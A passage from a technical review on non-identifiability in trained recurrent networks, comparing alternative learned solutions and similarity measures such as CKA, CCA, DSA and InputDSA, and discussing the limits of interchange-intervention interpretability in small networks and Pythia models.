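| Context-dependent integration | A line of approximate fixed points for each context | Oscillations that do not follow a line of fixed points |
| Flip-flop | Eight stable fixed points | Oscillations, with no stable fixed points for the eight outputs |
| Remembering an angle | A ring of approximate fixed points | Activity that keeps rotating during the delay |

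On context-dependent integration, all 40 standard networks learned the same kind of solution, and a linear map could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly. The penalized networks had unstable fixed points but did not use them, at least not directly, to store the running sum.

A network can hold a memory while its hidden state keeps changing. For example, it can store a number as the lag between two oscillations with the same frequency, because that lag stays constant. Qian and Pehlevan suggest that a theory of this kind may parallel their results.

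The new solutions also changed what a linear probe could decode. In the integration task, a linear probe could identify the context with high accuracy in the standard networks, but a nonlinear probe did better in the penalized networks, especially the first. In the angle task, the direction that best predicted the remembered angle stayed constant during the delay in the standard network but rotated in the first penalized network. A linear probe fitted at one moment in that network could therefore fail at another, even though the network still stored the angle.

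Standard networks usually performed better under the training conditions, but the penalized networks did better on some harder trials. The second penalized network did moderately better on context-dependent integration when the inputs were very noisy, and it still worked on longer trials. It also did better on the flip-flop task when noise was high. On the angle task, the first penalized network was clearly better when both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high, but clearly worse when that share was low. The second penalized network never did better than the standard networks on this task.

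These differences suggest that the penalized networks are more than noisy copies of the usual solution. But Qian and Pehlevan analyzed only two of them per task, so the results do not show how reliably the method produces an advantage. The penalized networks' flip-flop outputs also had small visible errors, so the experiments show that very different dynamics can nearly match standard performance, but not that they can match it exactly.

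### Several mechanisms for the same change of rhythm

Networks can also differ in which mechanism they use for each part of a task. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms (theta, alpha, beta and gamma) with frequencies from 4 to 50 cycles per second. A brief pulse on one of four input channels selects the rhythm. Each network has 100 tanh units and learns a time constant for each unit, which determines how quickly the unit responds. The output is the average activity of the units.

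Training rewards only the share of the output's power that falls in the correct frequency band. It doesn't constrain the amplitude, the timing of the peaks or the exact frequency within the band. All 20 networks learned the task, but their outputs could still differ in these ways.

Some features were consistent across the networks. Many units contributed to the slowest rhythm, theta, while a small group of fast units dominated the fastest rhythm, gamma. The rank correlation between a unit's time constant and the size of its oscillation averaged −0.15 for theta and −0.82 for gamma.

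To test whether the fast units mattered, Yamaguti and Nakamura held some units at their average activity and measured how much of each rhythm's power remained. Holding the fastest 10% reduced the median power of both beta and gamma to essentially zero. Holding the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power.

The networks changed rhythm through a combination of three mechanisms:

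- Different units become active.
- The average activity of the whole network shifts, which changes the frequency at which it oscillates.
- The units keep oscillating, but their timing changes so that they cancel or reinforce one another in the average.

In one network, mostly the same units produced beta and gamma oscillations. A shift in average activity moved the network from near one unstable fixed point to near another. The linearized dynamics near these points oscillate at 27.7 Hz (beta) and 34.4 Hz (gamma). Cancellation can change the output more simply, since two units with equal oscillations half a cycle apart together contribute nothing to the average, although both are active.

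The networks differed in how they produced a given pair of rhythms. For example, the correlation between the units' oscillation sizes during beta and gamma ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. It would therefore be true across these networks that fast units produce the gamma rhythm, but not that the network switches from beta to gamma by activating different units.

### What training finds and what the task allows

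The two early studies seem to conflict partly because they compared different things. Maheswaranathan and Williams classified networks mainly by their fixed points, so networks with very different geometry could count as having the same solution. Turner and colleagues also considered how networks behaved outside the training trials, which meant that two networks with identical outputs during training could count as different.

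The choice of task matters too, but late outputs do not fully explain why solutions vary. Leaving outputs unscored allows more solutions, but training may still find only one kind. The angle task requires the network to report the angle only after the delay, yet Qian and Pehlevan's standard networks consistently used a ring of fixed points. In a later study of stimulus recall, they show that gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution close to the persistent mode, even though the task scores only one moment and many other solutions exist.

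How often a solution appears among trained networks therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task. If all 40 of 40 trained networks have a line attractor, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the same procedure would produce other solutions at most about 7% of the time. We can infer little from this about a different procedure. For example, adding a similarity penalty was enough to produce other solutions.

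Changing the architecture can also change which solutions networks find. When Turner and colleagues trained GRUs and LSTMs on interval reproduction, some types of solution appeared in all architectures, but the most common type in GRUs did not appear in any of the 400 basic networks. A researcher who had trained only basic networks could easily have concluded that the task could not be solved that way.

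These results also limit what we can conclude when a trained network and a brain use the same mechanism. If both use a line attractor, the task might require one, or the brain and the training procedure might both tend to produce one even if other solutions would work. Qian and Pehlevan cite work by Pagan and colleagues, who trained many networks on a context-dependent decision task and found that the networks' solutions covered only one part of the range compatible with neural recordings.

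None of these studies shows that two networks with different dynamics give the same outputs for all inputs. If two of the tanh networks of Huang and colleagues meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem and no signed permutation of their units turns one into the other, they compute different functions, though their outputs are close on the training trials.

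## Measuring whether two networks have the same hidden dynamics

Every similarity measure ignores some differences between networks. To distinguish networks only when their functions differ, and always when they do, a measure would have to ignore all the changes that preserve the function and no others. These changes are signed permutations of the hidden units for typical tanh networks and any change of basis for linear ones. A measure that ignores fewer changes can rate networks with the same function as different, while one that ignores more can give a perfect score to networks with different functions.

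### Comparing weights

The permutation-matched weight distance that Huang and colleagues use is

d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where P ranges over all reorderings of the units and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As noted earlier, sign flips can make this distance positive for networks with the same function. For example, if a two-unit tanh network has a recurrent matrix with rows (0.9, 0.3) and (0, 0.5), flipping the sign of unit 2 changes the 0.3 to −0.3 and gives a distance of 0.6. Minimizing over signed permutations would remove this error. The formula also leaves out the input and readout weights, so networks with different functions can be at distance zero.

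For linear systems, neither kind of matching is enough, because the basis of the hidden state is arbitrary. *Alignment Distances on Systems of Bags* (2017) calls a plain Frobenius distance between parameters undesirable for this reason.

### Comparing hidden states

Other measures compare the hidden states that two networks produce on the same inputs. Let each row of X be the hidden state of the first network at one time step of one trial, and let the same row of Y be the corresponding state of the second. We subtract the mean from each column of both matrices.

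**Linear predictivity** is the share of the variance in Y that a linear map can predict from X:

r²(X → Y) = 1 − min over M of ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

Linear regression can compare two networks by predicting one network's hidden states, Y, from the other's, X. The score measures how well the prediction fits, and it does not change under any invertible linear transformation of X. If the prediction is imperfect, stretching Y in one direction can change the score, but rotating Y cannot. The score also depends on which network is used to predict the other.

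**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)**, in its linear form, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

It ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. Signed permutations are a special case of rotations and reflections.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this with sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations are the singular values of

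(XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2),

and their average is a common summary. CCA ignores any invertible linear change of either network. A variant called SVCCA, which Huang and colleagues use, first discards the directions with the least variance, so a change of basis can affect its score.

Linear networks 1 and 2 from the earlier section compute the same function in different bases. When both receive the same random inputs, linear predictivity is 1 in both directions and every canonical correlation is 1, but CKA is 0.985. Other changes of basis lower CKA much further. For example, stretching the hidden state of network 1 along its least variable direction, and adjusting the weights to match, lowers CKA with the original network towards 0.10.

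None of these measures depends on the readout. If network 1's readout weights were changed from (1, 1) to (1, −1), its response to a single input would start 0, 0.4, 0.56 instead of 2, 1.4, 1.06. Its hidden states would stay the same, so all three scores comparing the original network with the changed one would be 1.

The measures also don't depend on the order of time steps. Shuffling the rows of X and Y in the same way changes none of the scores, even though a recurrent network computes by turning each state into the next.

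### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to compare how hidden states change over time. It has four steps:

1. Join each hidden state to several earlier ones to form a longer vector, called a delay embedding.
2. Reduce these vectors to r coordinates, keeping the directions with the most variance and scaling them to have equal variance.
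3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the coordinates at the next step from the current ones.
4. Compute the distance between the two networks' matrices:

d(A₁, A₂) = min over orthogonal C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects without stretching. The linear fit in step 3 relies on Koopman theory, which says that even when a system's states change nonlinearly, its update acts linearly on functions of the state. There are infinitely many such functions, and the matrix A is a finite approximation of this linear rule.

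In one test, Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks with various architectures on the flip-flop task. A classifier could identify the architecture from distances between hidden-state trajectories, but did little better than chance with DSA distances. In another test, they chose the inputs to three kinds of noisy network so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. One kind had two stable states, another a line attractor and the third a single stable fixed point. DSA could distinguish them because the networks responded differently to noise.

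*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the calculation and chooses r automatically, but it still aligns the matrices with approximately orthogonal maps.

### Equivalent networks at a positive distance

Applied directly to the recurrent matrices of linear networks 1 and 2, without the delay embedding or the other preparatory steps, DSA's distance formula separates two networks with the same function. The matrices are

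A₁ = diag(0.9, 0.5) and A₂ with rows (0, 1) and (−0.45, 1.4).

Their Frobenius norms are 1.03 and 1.78. Rotations and reflections do not change the norm, so the distance must be at least the difference between the norms, 0.75. The exact minimum is 1.29.

The full DSA procedure can avoid this problem because step 2 gives every retained direction the same variance. If both networks receive the same inputs and step 2 drops no directions, their coordinates differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the distance is zero. The problem returns when step 2 drops directions. For example, with random inputs, no delays and r = 1, each fitted matrix is a single number, 0.85 for network 1 and 0.80 for network 2.

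Ostrow and colleagues note that one could instead minimize over all invertible matrices C, but the result would no longer be a true distance metric. The distance between A₁ and A₂ would be zero, but so would the distance between any two matrices with the same distinct eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 3) and (0, 0.5), from the earlier discussion of one-way couplings, would be at distance zero from A₁, although it turns the state (0, 1) into (3, 0.5) and A₁ turns that state into (0, 0.5). The relaxed measure would not reflect this difference in how the networks amplify noise.

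Two matrices can be at distance zero even if no change of basis turns one into the other. Let one matrix have rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), and the other be diag(0.9, 0.9). Rescaling the units of the first can shrink its off-diagonal entry to any positive number, so the minimization brings the distance as close to zero as we like. But only the first matrix can make a response grow before it fades.

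### Allowing nonlinear changes of coordinates

Two systems with updates f and g are topologically conjugate if a continuous one-to-one map h, with a continuous inverse, satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. The map between conjugate systems can induce a non-orthogonal change in their Koopman matrices, so DSA can report a large distance between the systems. An orthogonal change of coordinates can also perfectly align the Koopman operators of some systems that are not conjugate.

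Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, considers only alignments that come from a map between states. For each candidate map h, it fits a matrix P that describes how h transforms the chosen functions of the state. It then minimizes ‖PA₁ − A₂P‖ / ‖P‖ over the candidates. In tests on one-dimensional systems, this method recognized conjugate pairs that DSA did not, but the candidates always included the true map. A researcher comparing two trained networks would have to guess a suitable family of maps.

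Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, train a neural network to find a smooth, invertible map between the states of two continuous-time systems. Their method, DFORM, matches the direction of movement at each state but ignores speed by default.

Two networks can also be conjugate even though their memories decay at very different rates. With no input, linear one-unit networks with recurrent weights 0.9 and 0.5 are conjugate, because raising the size of the state to the power 6.58 and keeping its sign turns the first network's dynamics into the second's (0.9^6.58 ≈ 0.5). Yet a memory takes 6.6 steps to halve in the first network and one step in the second. Conjugacy also doesn't take inputs and outputs into account, unlike the isomorphism that Grigoryeva and Ortega use, which has to hold for every input and preserve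 the readout.

### Networks driven by input

DSA has no term for inputs, so it can separate identical networks that receive different ones. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit both a recurrent matrix A and an input matrix B, then compute

min over orthogonal C of ‖CK₁ − K₂‖², where K = (B, AB, A²B, …).

For controllable linear networks, this difference is zero exactly when one orthogonal matrix turns both A and B of one network into those of the other. The best C has a closed-form solution, which makes the comparison much faster than with DSA. Once C is known, the difference splits into a recurrent part and an input part. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) uses this split to compare networks with fixed recurrent weights.

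In simulations of 20-unit networks with only two units recorded, the method separated networks with different recurrent matrices better than DSA did. In one example, it scored 0.94 and DSA scored 0.60, where 1 means perfectly separated groups. The method models inputs as added to the state, but inputs to the gates of a gated network multiply the state, so it may fit such a network poorly.

Applying the formula directly to linear networks 1 and 2, with K = (B, AB), gives 1.65, so equivalent networks can still look different. An appendix proposes a version meant to ignore any invertible change of basis. It compares the eigenvalues of A and how strongly the input drives the component of the state along each eigenvector. But these strengths depend on the eigenvectors' lengths, which are arbitrary. With eigenvectors of length 1, they are 1 and 1 in network 1 and 1.35 and 1.12 in network 2. Multiplying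 each strength by the readout's response to the same eigenvector removes the dependence on length and gives 1 and 1 in both networks. These products and the eigenvalues together determine the Markov parameters. A measure that ignores every change of basis but still detects every change of function therefore needs the readout, which InputDSA leaves out.

Systems can also be compared by their behavior, without choosing hidden coordinates. *Distances between finite-horizon linear behaviors* (2025) represents a linear system by the subspace of all its possible trajectories of a fixed length, and measures the angles between two such subspaces. If the trajectories consist of inputs and outputs, networks 1 and 2 have the same subspace, so the distance between them is zero. *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems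 by first applying a fixed set of functions to the data. An invertible change of the resulting coordinates can alter the distance unless the change is orthogonal and the same for both systems, though according to the paper, whitening the data would remove this limitation.

### Hiding a computation behind irrelevant activity

Two networks can also look different because one has extra activity that never affects the output, such as the spare third unit with input weight 3 that we added to linear network 1 earlier. On random inputs, CKA between the original and enlarged networks is 0.30, and linear predictivity from the original to the enlarged network is 0.37. If the third unit instead receives its own independent random input, both scores fall to about 0.01. The original computation is still intact, so linear predictivity from the enlarged network to the original is exactly 1, and both canonical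 correlations are also 1.

Qian and Pehlevan analyze the general case in the appendix to their paper on alternative solutions. One network's activity occupies k dimensions, and the other's contains a rotated copy of it plus strong random noise in many other dimensions. With P recorded states, CKA is at most about √(k/P), and linear predictivity from the first network to the second is about k/P. For k = 3 and P = 10,000, these values are 0.017 and 0.0003. Linear predictivity from the second network to the first, which their similarity penalty uses, stays at 1.

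They reach the same conclusion for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between every pair of hidden states in one network with the corresponding distances in the other. They use the cosine between the two lists of squared distances. Their formula for this cosine equals the mean squared distance in the first network divided by the root mean square of those squared distances, which does not shrink as P grows, although they conclude that it shrinks in proportion to 1/P. If the states are spread evenly over the eight corners of a cube, the cosine falls only to about 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each list first, as in an ordinary correlation, would bring the score close to zero.

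DSA can also miss a computation if the activity is first reduced to fewer dimensions. Ostrow and colleagues kept only the ten most variable directions of each flip-flop network's activity before applying DSA. This is harmless if the remaining activity is negligible, but large irrelevant activity could fill those ten directions and exclude the ones that the readout uses.

### When noise narrows the choice of hidden states

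Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how freely hidden activity can vary in a feed-forward network with two linear layers. The hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ preserves the function. Their formula for all the weights that fit the training data as well as possible includes further freedom:

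- The hidden layer can respond to parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided the readout cancels any effect on the output.
- The weights from input directions that never occur in the training data can take any values.
- So can the readout weights from hidden directions that the training data never activate.

The dot products between the hidden responses to each pair of inputs can therefore vary almost arbitrarily. To demonstrate this, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden responses form the outline of an elephant. When they moved randomly among weights that compute the same function, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the kind of solution and only slightly on whether two networks computed the same function.

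Random noise in the inputs does not remove this freedom. It adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the function. Noise in the weights has a different effect. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

plus a constant, where the columns of X are now the training inputs. All the weights that minimize this sum give the same dot products between hidden responses, so only rotations and reflections of the hidden activity remain free.

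Suppose a network with two hidden units copies the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to its output. If W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5) and W₂ is its inverse, the two hidden responses are 15 degrees apart and the squared weights in both matrices sum to 22.2. The minimum sum is 4, which requires W₁ to be orthogonal and therefore makes the responses perpendicular. Input noise causes the same output error in both cases because W₂W₁ is the identity matrix.

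Braun and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks of rectified linear units to classify handwritten digits. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding unused ones preserved the function but made the output more sensitive to noise in the weights. For instance, an unused unit has a readout weight of zero, and noise in that weight lets the unit's irrelevant activity reach the output.

Some of this also applies to recurrent networks. Changing the basis of a linear network, rescaling the units of a rectified linear one, or adding spare units to any network can leave its outputs the same. But typical tanh networks that agree on all real inputs differ only by a signed permutation, which preserves every dot product between hidden states. So if two typical tanh networks receive the same inputs and their CKA is below 1, they must compute different functions. They may still agree on every input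 used in a task. Networks P and Q, for example, give the same outputs whenever the inputs are −1, 0 or 1, but their hidden states have different geometry.

The theorem about noise in the weights does not apply directly to recurrent networks. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so an error in one weight affects the output through many powers of that matrix, and the added error is no longer a sum of two squared norms. No one has proved whether robustness to weight noise selects a unique geometry in these networks.

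For minimal, stable linear recurrent networks, a similar result does hold for noise in the hidden state. Add the total squared activity after a single input of 1 to the total squared change in output after a disturbance of size 1 to each unit. If G and H are the matrices that give these two totals as their traces, a change of basis T turns the sum into

trace(MG) + trace(M⁻¹H), where M = TᵀT.

This function of M is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which uniquely determines the dot products between hidden states. The sum is 13.2 for linear network 1, the lowest possible value for its input-output function, and 39.7 for linear network 2. A preference for low activity and low sensitivity to noise would therefore favor the geometry of network 1, although both geometries are compatible with the same input-output function.

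### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the networks compute the same function? | Outputs, or Markov parameters for linear networks | A finite sample of outputs may miss differences |
| Are the weights the same apart from the order and signs of units? | Weight distance over signed permutations, including input and readout weights | Too strict for linear and rectified linear networks |
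| Does network X contain a linear copy of network Y's hidden state? | Linear predictivity from X to Y | Ignores anything else in X |
| Do the hidden states contain the same information up to a linear map? | Linear predictivity in both directions, or CCA if the states have equally many dimensions | Ignores size, so tiny signals count as much as large ones |
| Do the same inputs produce the same geometry? | CKA or RSA | Irrelevant activity can dominate |
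| Do the hidden states change over time in the same way? | DSA, or InputDSA if inputs drive the networks | Depends on the quality of the linear fit and the directions kept |
| Do the networks have the same kinds of fixed points and cycles? | Conjugacy-based analysis or DFORM | Can ignore speed, and the search may miss the right map |

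## What can be concluded from a learned network's hidden states

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusions about how networks work. They infer a network's mechanism from its outputs, generalize from one trained network to others, or try to describe a network's algorithm when they know all its weights.

Because of non-identifiability, we can't infer a network's mechanism from its outputs unless other evidence rules out the alternatives. Results from a single network are also weaker evidence about other networks, because another training run may find a different solution. We can still find out what a network with known weights does, but non-identifiability leaves open which description to use.

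### From behavior to mechanism

The outputs of a typical tanh network on all real inputs determine its weights up to a signed permutation of the hidden units, so a researcher could in principle infer its mechanism from its behavior. But the researcher would need exact outputs on a continuous range of inputs and would have to know in advance that the system is a tanh network. Experiments on an unknown system usually meet neither condition.

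The recurrent network and feed-forward chain that He and colleagues constructed (see the first section) behave identically at one delay. Each has four noisy units. In the recurrent network, every unit computes the parity of the other three, and the units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the chain, the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The input is the initial value of unit 1. The output is the value, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain.

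To see why the outputs match, write each unit's value as 1 or −1, so that parity becomes a product. A unit that is correct with probability p multiplies the correct value by a random sign with average 2p − 1. After two steps, unit 1 of the recurrent network is the product of the other three units' values at step 1, each of which is itself a product of three initial values. The initial value of unit 1 appears three times in total and the other initial values appear twice each, so the others cancel. What remains is the input multiplied by four random signs, whose product has average

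0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155.

In the chain, the input passes through two noisy copies, each with an average sign of 0.394, so the average sign after both is 0.394² = 0.155. In both systems, the output therefore equals the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' initial values.

The outputs match only at this delay. If the experimenter reads the output after one step, taking the chain's output from unit 2, the output probabilities can differ by up to 0.477. After three steps, with the chain's output taken from unit 4, they can differ by up to 0.074. So the example shows only that one type of behavioral experiment can be uninformative.

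Recording an interior unit also distinguishes the systems. Suppose an outcome has probability p in the real system and q in the alternative. Each trial then increases the logarithm of the odds in favor of the real system by an average of

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the recurrent network is the real system, and the experimenter reads unit 2 after one step with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. The reading matches the parity of units 1, 3 and 4 in 74% of trials. If the chain were the real system, the reading would match unit 1 in 65.8% of trials. These two predictions coincide for half of the initial states, where the average evidence per trial is only kl(0.74, 0.658) = 0.016. They are opposite for the other half, where the average is kl(0.74, 0.342) = 0.329. The overall average is 0.172 per trial, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about ln 20/0.172 =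 3.00/0.172 ≈ 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

Recording only some of a network's units can leave its mechanism undetermined. Suppose a parity network has five units, each of which reads the other four, and an experimenter records three of them from a known initial state. He et al. prove that the recordings depend on the two hidden units only through the product of their average signs. If the hidden units are correct 70% and 90% of the time, their average signs are 0.4 and 0.8, and the product is 0.32. If they are correct 75% and 82% of the time, their average signs are 0.5 and 0.64, and the product is again 0.32. Recordings of any length therefore have the same probabilities in both. Setting the value of one hidden unit once is enough to distinguish the two cases.

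### How many interventions a claim needs

He and colleagues extend this calculation to other claims about mechanisms. They consider all the mechanisms that would make a claim false and ask how hard it is to distinguish the closest one from the real mechanism. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against that closest alternative when the experimenter divides trials among the available experiments in the best way.

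Suppose an experimenter wants a rule for when to assert a claim. The rule must assert a false claim with probability at most α, and it must eventually assert the claim if it is true. He and colleagues prove that such a rule needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 5%, the records that lead to an assertion have a total probability of 1 under the real mechanism but at most 1/20 under the alternative. The average logarithm of the odds must therefore reach at least ln 20, and each trial contributes at most D*. If D* is zero, as for the input-output trials at a delay of two, no number of trials is enough.

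Many such claims about trained networks concern interchange interventions. The researcher runs a network on a base input and a donor input, copies the values of some units from the donor run into the base run, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the claim is that some set of units passes this test more than 90% of the time. If the best set passes with probability μ, then D* = kl(μ, 0.9).

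| Success rate of the best set | Information distance | Minimum average number of interventions, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 0.90 | 0 | No number is enough |

Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the amount needed. The method He and colleagues use in practice needed 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum in tests on recurrent networks and language models.

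Showing that no smaller set of units is enough usually takes more work, because the experimenter has to test every smaller set. In a network with six units, 21 sets contain one or two units. If each set succeeds 70% of the time, ruling out one set takes at least 19.5 interventions on average, and ruling out all 21 takes about 410.

A simpler approach is to estimate every set's success rate from the same small sample and report whether the best estimate exceeds the threshold. With many candidates, one estimate often exceeds it by luck. In language models, He and colleagues found that this approach, using 100 prompts, gave a false positive 38% of the time when the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold.

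### From one trained network to others

He and colleagues trained 30 GRUs, each with six hidden units, to report the parity of a binary sequence after every input. All 30 were correct on every sequence of length six. To find out which units carried the parity, they ran each network on two different three-bit prefixes, a donor and a base. They copied some units' values from the donor run into the base run, then continued the base run with three more bits. The intervention succeeded if the final output was the parity of the donor prefix and the last three bits combined. Copying no units would succeed about half the time, because about half of all prefix pairs have the same parity.

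The exact success rate was calculated for every set of units. The smallest set with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

Of the 30 networks, 19 carry parity in three units and 11 do not. Someone who had studied only one of the 19 could have wrongly concluded that all 30 do. From this sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of three-unit solutions under the same training procedure is about 44% to 80%.

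Reordering the units or flipping their signs doesn't change the size of the smallest set, so two networks whose smallest sets differ in size can't be converted into each other by these changes. The two networks may compute different functions on longer sequences or on inputs other than 0 and 1, which the experiment did not test. But even networks that agree on every binary sequence can have smallest sets of different sizes. In the sign network for parity, copying its single number always transfers the parity, but in the circle network both coordinates are necessary. If the base state is (1, 0) and the donor state is (0, 1), copying only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), which the network never reaches by itself and from which the output is 0.

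Part of the variation may come from the 90% threshold, since a pair of units with a success rate of 89% would not count. He and colleagues found this sensitivity in a language model they examined at five points late in its training. The model had to name the recipient at the end of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Its best pair of attention heads, the components that move information between words, had success rates of 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient set had two, three, three, three and two heads. With a threshold of 90%, two heads would have been enough every time.

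Other differences are too large for the threshold to explain. He and colleagues also compared ten training runs of another small language model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in their random seeds. Each run completed between 91% and 99% of such sentences correctly. In one run, copying a single head transferred the answer for 99.4% of the prompts, but in another, copying the best single head did so for only 23.6%.

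### From known weights to an algorithm

If we know all the weights of a network, we can compute every hidden state and the effect of every intervention, so the network itself is fully identified. But more than one algorithm may describe it. For example, the circle network can be described as counting 1s modulo 4 or as tracking their parity. These descriptions are compatible because the count determines the parity. The problem is more serious when descriptions at the same level of detail conflict and the usual tests do not distinguish between them.

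Méloux and colleagues looked for conflicting explanations of a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive-or. They count two explanations as conflicting if they account for the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where the network implements it. The network is small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, so they could test two common research strategies.

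Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for interpreting a network that computes exclusive-or. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behavior and then interpret the units in that part. Many parts computed exclusive-or without error, and each had several consistent interpretations as logic gates. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for units that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables would. They tried two algorithms, and for each they found several different sets of units that passed this test perfectly.

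Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so these tests impose fewer constraints than tests on a richer task would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem that does not depend on the task being small. Researchers often look for a variable in a combination of units by converting the hidden state into new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. They then replace the coordinates assigned to that variable with those from a donor run, convert the result back into a hidden state, and let the network continue.

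Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

- there are countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs always lead to different hidden states in every layer;
- in every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

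When the hidden state retains all the information in the input, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. It can compute the algorithm's variables from the input and, after an intervention, return a hidden state that produces the required output.

For example, we can add a second number, m, to the sign network for parity, where m stores the first input and never changes afterwards. The output is still s, which is 1 if the number of 1s so far is even and −1 if it is odd. A probe can read the first input from m with perfect accuracy, although the network never uses m to compute s.

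One incorrect description of this network is that it stores the first input separately, tracks the parity of the remaining inputs, and combines the two to produce the output. We can test this description using an alignment map with coordinates m and q, where q equals s if m is 0 and −s if m is 1, so q is the parity of all inputs after the first. If we replace m with its value from a donor run, keep q the same, and convert back to s and m, the network's output exactly matches the incorrect description.

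For example, after the base input 10, the hidden state has s = −1 and m = 1, so q = 1. If the donor's first input was 0, the intervention sets m to 0 and keeps q = 1. Converting back gives s = 1, which is the parity of the sequence 00. The description passes this test for every base and donor sequence, but only because the map changes s whenever the new m differs from the old one, since changing m by itself has no effect on the output.

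This map does not exist for the original sign network, because the histories 11 and 00 lead to the same value of s, so no function of s can recover the first input. This violates the theorem's assumption that different inputs lead to different hidden states. A recurrent network that discards irrelevant details, as the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe partly learned to do, therefore allows fewer false alignments. No recurrent network with finite precision can have a different hidden state for every input sequence if sequences can be arbitrarily long.

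Neither Méloux and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues experimented on recurrent networks, so the problems they found are not specific to recurrence. Sutter and colleagues tested their theorem on feed-forward networks and on Pythia language models, using the sentence-completion task described above. With flexible nonlinear maps, interchange interventions matched the chosen algorithm almost perfectly even in language models with random weights. The interventions also matched it well in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

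### Restricting the alignment maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. In the example above, this rules out the incorrect description. With a linear map, the value of s after the intervention is a sum of one number from the donor state and one from the base state. Call the donor's number f₀ or f₁, depending on its first input, and the base's number g₊ or g₋, depending on whether the remaining inputs have even or odd parity. The incorrect description requires

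f₀ + g₊ > 0, f₁ + g₊ < 0, f₀ + g₋ < 0 and f₁ + g₋ > 0.

The two positive sums add up to f₀ + f₁ + g₊ + g₋, and so do the two negative sums. The total cannot be both positive and negative, so at least one of the four predictions must fail. If all four cases are equally common, no linear map can succeed more than 75% of the time.

Limiting a probe's complexity does not rule out the probe that reads m, because that probe is already linear. Such a limit therefore cannot show that a network uses the variable a probe decodes.

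Linear maps can also miss variables that a network uses. The output of the circle network depends on parity, but no single direction exists along which copying the state always transfers parity from one run to another. A linear map works only if the researcher copies the whole state, which does not show how the network stores parity.

Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps tracked the learning of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model more closely than nonlinear maps did. The model began to learn the sentence-completion task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task, while linear maps came close only when training was complete. This suggests that linear maps are more informative here, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify that intuition. Even the linear maps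 sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

The choice of map can also change which layer appears to contain a variable. In a three-layer feed-forward network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps matched the intermediate comparisons much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. A researcher who reports that a variable is present in one layer but not in another needs to specify the kind of map used.

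### Requiring interventions

Another reply is to require that changing a variable changes the output as predicted. This test correctly rules out the claim that the network in the example uses m, because replacing m with its value from another run, while leaving s alone, doesn't change the current output or any later output.

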